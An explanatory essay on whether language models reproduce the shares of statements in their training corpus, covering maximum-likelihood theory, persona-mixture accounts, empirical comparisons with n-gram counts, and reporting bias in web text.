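# What statistical aggregate of its training corpus a language model reproduces

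## How language models predict text, and three accounts of what they reproduce

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train a neural network on a very large collection of text, called the corpus, by adjusting the network's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The corpora for today's large models include text from across the internet, written by people who disagreed with each other, made mistakes, copied one another and published in very unequal amounts. A model's predictions draw on all of these writers. Some researchers describe the result as a count of what those people wrote, and others as a collection of models of different kinds of writer. Some evidence fits neither description well.

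### From tokens to answers

Language models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Given any text so far, it outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to one and are called the next-token distribution.

The text that people write has a matching quantity. Take a phrase such as "The United", find every place where it occurs, and count what follows: "States" in many places, "Kingdom" in others. For a text *t* and a possible next token *w*, the count gives a fraction:

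$$\text{share of } w \text{ after } t = \frac{\text{number of times } w \text{ follows } t}{\text{number of times } t \text{ occurs}}$$

The corpus conditional distribution is the set of such shares in the source the corpus comes from, and counting in the corpus estimates it. Training normally presents one occurrence at a time, each with a single next token, so the same phrase pulls the model towards "States" at one moment and "Kingdom" at another. Sathe and Sarawagi (2024), in *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions*, expect a converged model to settle on the fractions counted in the corpus. They also tried giving models these fractions directly during training, but only for short phrases, because long ones seldom repeat. A prompt of a paragraph or more usually occurs at most once in the corpus, so the model has no fraction to copy and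 must base its probabilities on what it learned from other, similar text.

To produce an answer, the software computes the next-token distribution, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end. The rule for picking is called the decoding method. Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with probability 0.6 comes up about six times in ten. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. For example, a two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has probability 0.2.

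*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the usual term "base model" for a model that has had only this prediction training. Given a question, a base model continues the kind of document in which the question might appear, so the next lines could be an answer or the second question of a quiz. Developers then usually train the model further on instructions, ratings or rewards to produce a post-trained model.

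### One bridge, two opening dates

Suppose that 100 authors each write "The bridge opened in" once, followed by a year, and that each year is a single token. Sixty write 1932 and forty write 1934. The bridge opened only once, so at least forty authors are wrong, but the sentences don't show which ones. What probability should a model trained on this text assign to each year, and which year should it give someone who asks?

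On the poll account, a model's probability for a claim equals the share of authors, or of statements, that make it. The two shares are equal here because every author writes once. The model gives 0.6 to 1932 and 0.4 to 1934, whatever text comes before the sentence. Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents rely on something close to this account. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 everyday statements. They treated a 90 per cent probability of "yes" as representing an imaginary population in which 90 per cent agree. They assumed that a model is likelier to accept a statement the more often people in the training data endorse it. They concede that this assumption has no theoretical backing and rests on earlier studies in which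 models approximated public opinion.

Nguyen and colleagues' results only partly support the poll account. They scored each statement by how widely a population shared a judgement of it. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, while scores from random halves of the human sample correlated with each other at 0.60. However, many of the models had been post-trained, and the researchers suspect that this pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The shortfall is therefore weaker evidence against the poll account of a base model than it first seems.

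The mixture account starts from the fact that text comes from particular people. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model can form an estimate of the sort of agent likely to have produced the text so far, and that this estimate then shapes the continuation. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) applies the idea to true and false statements. On its hypothesis, writers who tend to be truthful resemble each other, much as the *New York Times* and the BBC share beliefs and a style, and a model can tell from a prompt whether it belongs with that group. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the account into a formula. Adapted to the bridge, with *z* standing for a type of author, it reads:

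$$P(1932 \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{z} P(1932 \mid z)\; P(z \mid \text{prompt})$$

Each type of author has a fixed probability of writing 1932, and the prompt changes only how much weight each type receives. Suppose fifty of the authors are engineers, of whom 45 write 1932, and fifty are travel writers, of whom 15 do, which gives sixty in all, as before. If the sentence alone gives no hint of who is writing, each type gets a weight of 0.5 and the probability of 1932 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If two paragraphs about load tests and rivets come before the sentence and raise the engineers' weight to 0.9, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. If the paragraphs are about sunsets and seafood instead, and the weights are reversed, it falls to 0.36 and 1934 becomes the more likely year.

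Kang and colleagues write the formula for human text, where it follows from the ordinary rules of probability, however writers differ. It does not show that a network trained only to predict tokens comes to represent types of author and to reweight them as the prompt changes, and that claim is open to dispute. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) presents the claim as a hypothesis and gives a reason to expect it: a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, so a model that learns them will predict that speaker's text better.

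The remaining account is a looser collection of reasons why a trained model's probabilities might differ from the shares in the text. One reason is generalisation. Marks and colleagues give the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To predict the rest well, a model needs the method of long multiplication, because it cannot rely on having counted how that solution continues. Similarly, if other documents in the corpus describe traffic crossing the bridge in 1933, a model that connects the two facts might give 1932 more than 0.6, even though the split among the 100 authors is unchanged.

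Limited capacity has a different effect, because it can lead a model to give probability to text that nobody wrote. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on arithmetic problems that had only correct solutions, then compared the probability of each correct solution with that of about 17 wrong ones that never appeared in training. At 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the correct solution held 99.7 per cent of the probability shared among these strings. At 3.5 million, the smallest size, it held 64.1 per cent, and the wrong solutions held the rest. The equivalent in the bridge example is a model that gives some probability to 1933.

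Consistency among the errors may matter too. In Krestnikov's main experiment, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. The largest of the four original models gave it 59 per cent when the errors were random, but showed no preference for it when the errors all followed one false rule. If something similar holds for dates, it would matter whether the forty authors who wrote 1934 made independent mistakes or copied from a table in which every date is two years late. The experiment used small models and school mathematics and did not test dates, so this is a large extrapolation.

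In the bridge example, a poll and a mixture both give 0.6 when the prompt is the bare sentence, so a match there cannot distinguish them. To do that, one has to change the text before the sentence and see whether the shares change. A clear departure from 0.6 on the bare sentence would count against both accounts, unless the wording already hints at one type of author.

### What training aims at, what a model learns, and what decoding does

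Much of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing between the aim of training, the state of the trained model and the effect of the decoding method, even though someone can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Training aims to minimise cross-entropy loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the text that actually occurs. For the 100 bridge sentences, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give the lowest penalty. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the general version of this result: where every expert is equally likely to supply each example, the ideal learner's distribution is the plain average of the experts' distributions. This ideal learner has unlimited data and can take any form. Kang and colleagues similarly assume representative data and training that runs to convergence. Both results describe the distribution that training aims for, and real training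 may stop some way short of it.

How far a model falls short of matching its corpus is an empirical question, and a hard one to answer for large corpora. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) take it as a working hypothesis that a model's conditional distribution approximately matches the statistics of its training text. They note that the full conditional structure of a modern corpus can't be estimated directly, because most long contexts are too rare, so they used the frequencies of single words instead. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on up to four different corpora and found that a corpus whose word frequencies were closer to those of a test generally produced a model that scored higher on it. But word frequencies are a coarse measure, and a model could reproduce them accurately while getting the relative probabilities of 1932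 and 1934 after a particular sentence wrong.

Decoding is the last step, and it can hide the probabilities a model assigns. Suppose a trained model gives 1932 a probability of 0.63 and 1934 a probability of 0.37. About 630 of a thousand sampled answers will be 1932, but with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, all thousand will be 1932. Greedy decoding would also return 1932 every time if its probability were 0.51, 0.6 or 0.84. Someone who sees only the greedy answer therefore has almost no evidence about which account is correct, and could easily think the model assigns nearly all its probability to one date.

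Zhang and colleagues showed how much this stage can affect a model's output. They trained a model on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. At a very low temperature, a setting that concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, the model played at a rating of about 1500. At higher temperatures, the same network did not beat the players it learned from. They describe the effect as a majority vote among the players. This leaves open whether Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about when majorities are right, applies to it.

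### Base models and the systems in use

Few people who ask an AI system a question in 2026 get an answer sampled directly from a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers usually pre-train a base model, refine it through post-training, and then build it into a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. Many systems now also generate intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to the report, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. If asked about the bridge, such a system might look up the operator's website, compare its dates with those elsewhere, and answer 1932, adding that some sources give 1934. The process starts from the base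 model's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but the reply may barely reflect them.

Researchers differ over how post-training changes the base model's distribution. Marks and colleagues think it mostly selects and refines one character, the assistant, from the many the base model can already simulate, though they are unsure how complete that picture is. Kang and colleagues emphasize that the personality behind the text no longer depends much on the prompt, so the model no longer adapts to different speakers as a mixture should.

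They also measured the change in seven pairs of openly available models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They compared the probability each model assigned to its own continuations of a dialogue with the probability it assigned to what people had actually written. For the base models the two were nearly equal, as expected if both came from the same distribution. The instruction-tuned versions assigned much higher probability to their own output than to the human text. Near-equality does not prove that a base model matches human writing, since two quite different distributions can agree on an average. The gap in the tuned models more clearly indicates a mismatch, and it makes a chat assistant's answers poor evidence about frequencies in the corpus.

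## What maximum-likelihood training aims at

For each prediction, the training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for 0.5 and 4.6 nats for 0.01. Cross-entropy loss is the average of these penalties over the corpus. Minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing the product of all those probabilities, which statisticians call the likelihood of the data, hence the name "maximum likelihood".

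### Why the best prediction is a set of shares

Take a single context, meaning the text that comes before a token. Let *p(w)* be the share of times that token *w* follows this context in the corpus, and *q(w)* the probability that the model gives it. The average penalty after this context splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_w p(w)\ln q(w) \;=\; -\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w) \;+\; \sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

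The first sum on the right is the entropy of the corpus shares. It is zero when only one token follows the context and grows as the continuations become more varied. It does not depend on the model, so training cannot reduce it. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the corpus shares to the model's probabilities. Because ln *x* is never greater than *x* − 1, this sum is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model assigns exactly the corpus shares.

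The table gives the log loss of five predictions for the bridge example, where the corpus shares are 0.6 and 0.4. The last column gives the share of wrong guesses if the model samples a year from its probabilities.

| Probabilities for 1932 and 1934 | Log loss (nats) | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.673 | 48% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.984 | 42% |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 2.764 | 40.02% |
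| 1 and 0 | infinite | 40% |

The two columns rank the predictions almost in reverse. A loss that counts only right and wrong guesses, known as 0-1 loss, is lowest for a model that always answers 1932, and this would be equally true if the split were 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Log loss penalises that same answer infinitely, because it gives no probability to something that forty authors wrote. The choice of log loss is why training aims at a set of shares and not at a winner. (Some other losses would do this too. Squared error on the probabilities also has its minimum at 0.6 and 0.4.)

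Scoring of the 0-1 kind comes in after pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a blank or an "I don't know". Developers who tune a model to do well on these benchmarks push it towards a single answer, but a base model has not had that tuning.

The log loss is also nearly flat around its minimum. A model that gave both years 0.5 would not favor the majority year at all, yet its loss would be only 0.02 nats above the minimum. For a model that gave 0.63 and 0.37, the excess would be about 0.002 nats. Correcting an error of that size lowers the training loss very little, particularly when the context makes up a tiny part of the corpus, so the model is unlikely to reproduce the shares exactly.

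### What the loss counts

Over a whole corpus, each context contributes to the loss in proportion to how common it is. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) groups the training loss by distinct context in this way:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \pi(t)\,\Big[\,\text{entropy}(p_t) + \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\,\Big]$$

Here *π(t)* is the share of token positions at which the context is *t*, so every position in the training text weighs the same. The formula has no terms for authors, documents or beliefs. A 10,000-token article contributes a hundred times as many predictions as a 100-token note. Someone who writes the bridge sentence twice contributes two occurrences, and someone who knows the right date but never writes it contributes none. Even a denial, such as "It is a myth that the bridge opened in 1934", adds an occurrence of 1934 after "the bridge opened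 in".

Sathe and Sarawagi trained models directly on the share of times each token followed a given short phrase in the corpus. These models reached the same loss on new text with nearly 50 per cent fewer training steps. The method kept the same training aim but made the signal less noisy.

The context in the formula is everything the model can see before the token, which may be thousands of tokens. "The bridge opened in" is the whole context only when a block of training text begins with those words. Everywhere else they appear, the loss applies to the prediction after a longer passage that ends with them.

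*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Timothy Nguyen, 2024) compares two small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. One was trained normally, and the other could use only one previous token to predict the next. The second model's predictions were much closer to how often each token follows a given token in the corpus. The first had also learned these frequencies to some extent, and better for common tokens than for rare ones.

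*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) examines the same problem in larger models. The models' predictions fitted next-token counts taken at the beginnings of training blocks about as well as counts taken one token later or from the middle of the block. If models learned only the exact predictions that training scores, the counts from the beginnings should have fitted better. Models therefore learn something like the overall share of each next token after a short phrase, even though training seldom scores that share directly.

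### Contexts that occur only once

Counting continuations is of little use for long contexts. The models in Izzo's study belong to Pythia, an openly available family that processes up to 2,048 tokens at a time. Strings of 20 tokens or more seldom recur in their training corpus, so Izzo estimates that at most about 1 per cent of positions have a context that is likely to repeat. At nearly all the others, the corpus contains only one continuation, so a model that reached the absolute minimum of the training loss would give that token a probability of 1. It would reproduce the corpus, but its training would not determine its predictions on new text.

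Kalai and colleagues describe a model that picks a training document at random and repeats it. If the documents contain no errors, neither does the output, but the model fails at its task of estimating the distribution that the documents come from. Kalai and colleagues add that matching this distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data, and they expect even well-trained base models to make errors, for instance on facts that the corpus states only once.

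Shares in the collected text can differ greatly from shares in its source. Suppose one engineer's article has two paragraphs about load tests before the bridge sentence, and nobody else wrote those paragraphs. After them, 1932 is counted once and no other year is counted, so its share is 1. But five of the fifty engineers in the example wrote 1934, and another engineer with a similar article might have done so too. A useful model should give 1932 a probability closer to 0.9, which has to come from other engineers' texts because the two paragraphs occur only once.

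Zero counts have the same problem. Most tokens never follow a given context in the corpus. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) attributes some of these zeros to chance in sampling and others to the fact that many tokens cannot validly come next. None of the 100 authors wrote that the bridge opened in 1931, but someone else could have, whereas nobody would have written that it "opened in of". Both continuations have a count of zero, and a model that gave 1931 a probability of zero would incur an infinite loss the first time that date followed the same context in new text.

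To do better than counting, a model has to assume that some contexts resemble others. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) shows, for one statistical model of text, that no method learns at a faster rate than counting short sequences without assumptions about how the context affects the next word. Real models represent each token as a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. What a model learns from sentences about viaducts can then affect its predictions about bridges.

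The assumption can also fail. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested transformers on artificial languages in which the next-symbol probabilities after each context were arbitrary, so that one context carried no information about another. The transformers did worse than methods based on counting.

A finite model cannot memorise everything. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with *k* parameters and a vocabulary of *ω* tokens can exactly match at most *k*/(*ω* − 1) arbitrary next-token distributions. With 12 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is about 240,000 contexts. Training a Pythia model involves about 300 billion predictions. The model can handle so many only because contexts have a lot in common.

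The training objective does not fully determine a model's predictions. Two models with the same training loss could assign different probabilities to a paragraph that neither was trained on, because they generalise from different similarities between texts.

### How closely trained models follow the counts

Researchers usually compare models with n-gram counts, which look only at the last few tokens. 5-gram counts, for example, show what fraction of the time each token follows a given sequence of four. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed this length limit. For each position in a new document, their program finds the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurs in the corpus, and counts the tokens that follow it there. They used the Pile, a public corpus with 360 billion tokens after they removed documents that overlapped with the test data.

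Even in a corpus of that size, the median match was six tokens long. For more than half of the positions, the matching text had only one continuation in the corpus. The counts gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5 in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for 5-gram counts. That is high for a method that does not model meaning, but simple lookup was not enough for more than half of the tokens.

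Liu and colleagues then combined the counts with neural models by taking a weighted average of the two distributions. They measured the result by perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 6.25 on new text, and adding the counts lowered it to 5.75. GPT-J had itself been trained on the Pile, so its training had not captured everything that counting could.

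Nguyen compared predictions with counts more directly, using a 160-million-parameter model and a corpus of 480 million tokens of simple children's stories. The more often a seven-token context occurred in the corpus, the closer the model's distribution came to the next-token frequencies counted there. For rare contexts the results varied widely, and some predictions had almost no overlap with the counts. Many of these predictions were much closer to the counts for a shorter part of the same context. The model behaved as if it ignored the earlier tokens when the full sequence was too rare to learn from.

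On stories outside the training set, Nguyen looked for the rule that best matched the model's prediction among 378 counting rules, which could also skip words or treat them as wildcards. The best rule agreed with the model on the most probable token in 79 per cent of cases, and in 68 per cent for a larger model trained on Wikipedia. Nguyen picked the rule after seeing the model's prediction, so these percentages don't measure how well a rule chosen in advance would do. A single fixed rule that used the longest available match agreed only 57 per cent of the time on the stories. Agreement on the top token, like a greedy answer, also gives little information about the shares behind it.

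The length of context that affects a language model's predictions changes during training. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested more than 1,400 versions of models, saved at different points in training and covering three types of network, on sentences absent from the training data. The models' probabilities first resembled the overall frequencies of single words, then the counts of word pairs, then those of longer sequences.

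Three measures (a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context) together explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. This share peaked early in training, when word frequency dominated, and then fell, most of all in the largest models. After the first steps of training, it never dropped below 50 per cent. The models also continued to overpredict common words relative to their 5-gram probabilities.

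The predictions of larger models match counts of short word sequences less closely. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a rank correlation with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia of 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Larger models may still follow the corpus at least as faithfully as smaller ones. How often a word comes next after a whole paragraph differs from how often it comes next after the paragraph's last four words, so a model that makes better use of the paragraph should depart from the 5-gram counts.

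Izzo's study avoids this problem by counting what follows the entire context. It covers Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters and about 84,000 contexts of varying length and frequency from their training corpus. Izzo measured the distance between two distributions as how much probability must move to turn one into the other. The distance between 0.63/0.37 and 0.6/0.4 is 0.03, and distributions with no overlap are at distance 1. For 20 per cent of the contexts, the distance between the model's predictions and the corpus counts was at most 0.0056, which is close to a perfect match. Agreement generally improved with model size.

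The best matches were mostly templates and computer code that recur thousands of times with the same continuation. They show that models learn fixed phrases, but they don't test whether a model can reproduce a split among several continuations. Many of the worst matches don't indicate a flaw in the model. For example, the phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the corpus. After it, the 12-billion-parameter model spread its probability about as widely as an even choice among 470 tokens. Its distance from the single recorded continuation was close to 1, as it should be for a model that has not memorised the sentence.

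The more troubling failures were in contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, where the counts are much more reliable. In these contexts, the 12-billion-parameter model was further from the counts when the continuations were more varied (rank correlation 0.81). Chance differences between training runs do not seem to explain the gap between models and counts in general. In the larger models for which Izzo could compare several runs, the runs were closer to each other than to the counts. The limited size of the output layer does not seem to explain the gap either, because a simple approximation with the same limit fitted the counts far better than the trained models did.

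This is only indirect evidence about the bridge sentence. Izzo's examples of frequent but badly matched contexts are short fragments of code and markup that can continue in dozens or hundreds of ways, while the bridge sentence has two continuations. The match was also better for longer contexts. The 12-billion-parameter model started training from incorrectly set initial values, so a correctly initialized model of that size might match the counts more closely.

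## What a poll of authors would count, and whether models match it

A model could match every count in its corpus and still be a poor guide to what people think, because those counts may not resemble a poll's. A pollster asks a whole population, or a random sample of it, the same question in the same words, hopes for sincere answers, and records each person once. The poll account holds only if every author in a corpus is asked and answers the same question, says what they believe, and is counted once, but nobody arranges this when people write for the web.

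The bridge example was simple because each of the 100 authors wrote one sentence about the same thing. Now suppose these authors come from a town where 10,000 people have a view on the date. Of these, 9,000 believe it is 1932 and assume everybody knows this, so only one in 150 writes it down. The other 1,000 believe it is 1934 and think they are correcting a common mistake, so one in 25 writes it down. The corpus again contains 60 sentences with 1932 and 40 with 1934, even though 90% of these people believe the date is 1932.

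In general, let *b* be the share of people who believe 1932, and let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the average number of times that a believer in 1932 and a believer in 1934 write their date. Then:

$$\text{share of 1932 in the corpus} = \frac{b\,m_1}{b\,m_1 + (1-b)\,m_2}$$

For the town, the two products are 0.9/150 = 0.006 and 0.1/25 = 0.004, so the corpus share is 0.6. This share equals *b* only if both groups write equally often or everyone agrees. A model trained on these sentences cannot work out *b*, because a town split 60 to 40 in which both groups wrote equally often would produce the same text. The averages also don't show who wrote the sentences, since forty sentences count the same whether they come from one enthusiast or forty people.

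### Who writes, and how often

On most questions, most people write nothing. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured how much of a corpus takes a political side. They sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of four corpora used to train base models, leaving out code and mathematics, and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, only 5.4 per cent of the documents leaned either way. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all four corpora, by a factor of between 1.66 and 2.55. (The true factor may be higher, since in a test on news articles the labelling missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones.)

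These figures count each document once, whoever wrote it, so they are weak evidence of how many people hold each view. Ceron and colleagues compared them with the answers of models trained on these corpora. They gave the models 239 policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, varying the wording and sampling 2,160 answers to each statement. They compared the models' support for eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules, with the balance of documents for and against each policy. The correlation was 0.88, and most of the base models, which had no post-training, also showed the pattern.

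This correlation is good evidence that models lean furthest where their documents lean furthest. It is weaker evidence that the shares match, because a model that exaggerated every lean in the same proportion would produce the same correlation. The corpora also resembled each other closely on the eight policies, so a model might be following its own corpus or just what is common to English text on the web.

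Comparing a corpus with a real poll is a more direct test. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used a survey in which 1,500 to 2,158 people per case sided with or against the US Supreme Court on 32 cases. They searched five corpora for documents on the same cases and used a language model to rate how far each document supported the ruling. For a case about execution by lethal injection, the search of the Dolma corpus returned 206 documents. Eight models then answered the survey questions. Their answers strongly reflected the leanings of the corpora but did not correlate strongly with the respondents' answers, which would be surprising if the corpora represented the public well.

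All eight models had been through post-training, and only two had trained on exactly the corpus that Xu and colleagues compared them with. For some of the others, the researchers used the nearest public substitutes. The result is therefore stronger evidence against treating a corpus as a survey of the public than for any particular account of base models.

### What people bother to write

Writers also choose what to write about. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, gave the name "reporting bias" to the gap between how often things happen or hold true and how often people write about them. They wanted to warn researchers who collected general knowledge from text and assumed that frequent statements were more likely to be true. Their main source was a set of phrase counts that Google made around 2006 from about a trillion words of web text.

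In these counts, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Won the race" occurs more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. "Was late" is about fifteen times as common as "was on time". Gordon and Van Durme also ran a program called Knext, which turns sentences into general claims about the world. It produced the claim "a person may have eyes" almost a million times and "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times.

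Crashes allow a rough measurement of the effect because official counts of them exist. The last column below shows the number of mentions divided by the number of crashes in the United States in 2006. The web pages also described crashes from other years and countries, so only the very large differences between rows are informative.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
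|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers try to be as informative as the occasion requires and no more. Nobody writes about "the man with two legs", because readers assume it. They add that people mention what they value even when it is unsurprising, so a reporter covering a forest fire gives the number of houses lost but not the number of chipmunks killed. A scratch on someone's left arm may be unusual, but it is too trivial to report. The bias also varies with the kind of text, since a sports page and a business newspaper over-report different things.

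This distorts some comparisons more than others. Few people write that humans have spleens, but nearly all who address the question agree, so a poll of them would still give the right answer. A poll misleads when one answer is worth writing down and another is not. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana", because a writer who sees a yellow banana usually just calls it a banana. Counting the colors that writers give to bananas would favor green, although most of those writers would say "yellow" if asked. The bridge town has the same problem, because people there write the date mainly when they think others have got it wrong.

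Counting claims in text also fails to separate sincere claims from insincere ones. Knext extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. The second claim makes up 28 per cent of the total, but nobody would take that as the share of authors who believe it. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that such claims can come from inaccurate or fantastical texts, or from denials that the program misread. Repetition distorts the counts further. Song lyrics appear on many websites, and repeated mentions of the film *True Lies* led Knext to extract the claim that lies may be true.

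Authors are also answering different questions, most of them unstated. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, gave paid writers the same 100 photographs with one of four sets of instructions. With the instructions from a widely used set of captioned images, 2 per cent of the captions mentioned something absent from the picture, and 2 per cent described what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things explicitly, the shares rose to 52 and 44 per cent. The writers could evidently see and describe what was missing, so its rarity in ordinary captions reflects what they took their task to be. Requiring longer captions didn't have this effect, as the writers just added more of what they already tended to mention.

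### Whether models inherit the bias

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated some of these comparisons with the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They had the models complete sentences such as "The person is", and recorded the scores they gave to 20 actions and events, from blinking to being murdered. They compared the relative scores with estimates of how often each thing happens in a lifetime, and with phrase counts from the web.

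The models were closer to real life than the text in some cases. Breathing made up 24 per cent of the real-life total but only 0.4 per cent of the total in the web counts, and BERT gave it 2 per cent. But the models overstated rare events more than the text did. Being murdered has a real-life share of almost zero, but its share was about 3 per cent in the web counts, 5 per cent in BERT and 8 per cent in RoBERTa. Measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence over the whole list, the models were further from real life than the web counts were. The divergence was 2.94 for the web counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

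Shwartz and Choi conclude that the models amplify the bias in their training text, but the phrase counts came from a general collection of web text, and the models had trained on other corpora. BERT's corpus included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people, and Shwartz and Choi themselves suggest this as a reason for BERT's high score for dying. The prompt "The person is" is also not a question about what people do most often, so we shouldn't expect a model that predicts text well to continue it with "breathing".

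Color gives a cleaner test because people can say what color things typically are. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that the color probabilities of small language models correlated more strongly with the text than with human perception. For objects with one typical color, the models' predictions exaggerated the text's bias by about 5 per cent, averaged over the models.

Larger models did much better. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave models prompts such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" for 521 objects and measured the probabilities of eleven colors. For the 198 objects with a single typical color, the most frequent color in Google's book counts was correct 44 per cent of the time. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, was correct 71 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent when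 the prompt began with five solved examples. The largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, reached 81 per cent with five examples.

Across all 521 objects, the correlation between GPT-3's answers and human judgments rose steadily with model size, from 0.25 to 0.62 with five examples. The correlation with the book counts rose from 0.42 to 0.57 and then levelled off. This could mean that large models correct for reporting bias, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues suggest that they may instead be matching the corpus more closely. The book counts covered only phrases of two or three words. The corpus also contains statements about what most bananas look like, and after words such as "most", the usual color may well be the most common continuation. A model that used the whole prompt would then say "yellow". RoBERTa, a much smaller model, put green first even with a prompt of this kind.

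Scale helped less with the omissions in image captions. Kamath and colleagues tested whether OpenCLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, could tell if one object was on, under, left of or right of another. They estimate that only 0.1 per cent of the captions in the training corpus really describe such positions. The models scored between 26 and 31 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and neither more parameters nor more captions improved the result. Some commercial models scored above 90 per cent, but their developers had not published the training data, so it is unclear whether size or better data made the difference.

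OpenCLIP matches captions to pictures rather than predicting the next token, so the comparison with language models is loose. Still, Kamath and colleagues offer a plausible reason why color should be easier. Black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, so a model can apply what it learns from one object to another, but "before a game" and "before an exam" have little in common visually. A model can fill a gap in the text by generalising from other text, but it has little to generalise from where writers leave out the whole subject.

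### A poll under ideal conditions

When a model does not match public opinion, the cause could be the corpus or the model, and it is hard to tell which because real corpora violate so many of the poll account's premises. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, avoided most of the problems with real corpora by generating their own. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors and trained a separate language model from scratch on each society's writings.

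The authors in these societies write about how 200 items are ordered, using an artificial language with two relations. Betz and Richardson suggest thinking of the items as tennis players and the relations as "taller than" and "shorter than". Each author ranks some of the players in a strict order and has no view about the rest, so their beliefs are consistent. They write only comparisons they believe, often as short arguments such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, so A is taller than C".

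The societies differed in how much of the ranking all their authors shared, from none to three quarters of the players. In half of the societies, authors could express every belief they held, while in the other half they could only compare players fewer than 50 places apart in their own ranking. Every society produced 101,000 texts, with equal contributions from all its authors. No author lied, and no comparison was more interesting than another. The societies fell short of a poll only because some authors had no view or no way to express it.

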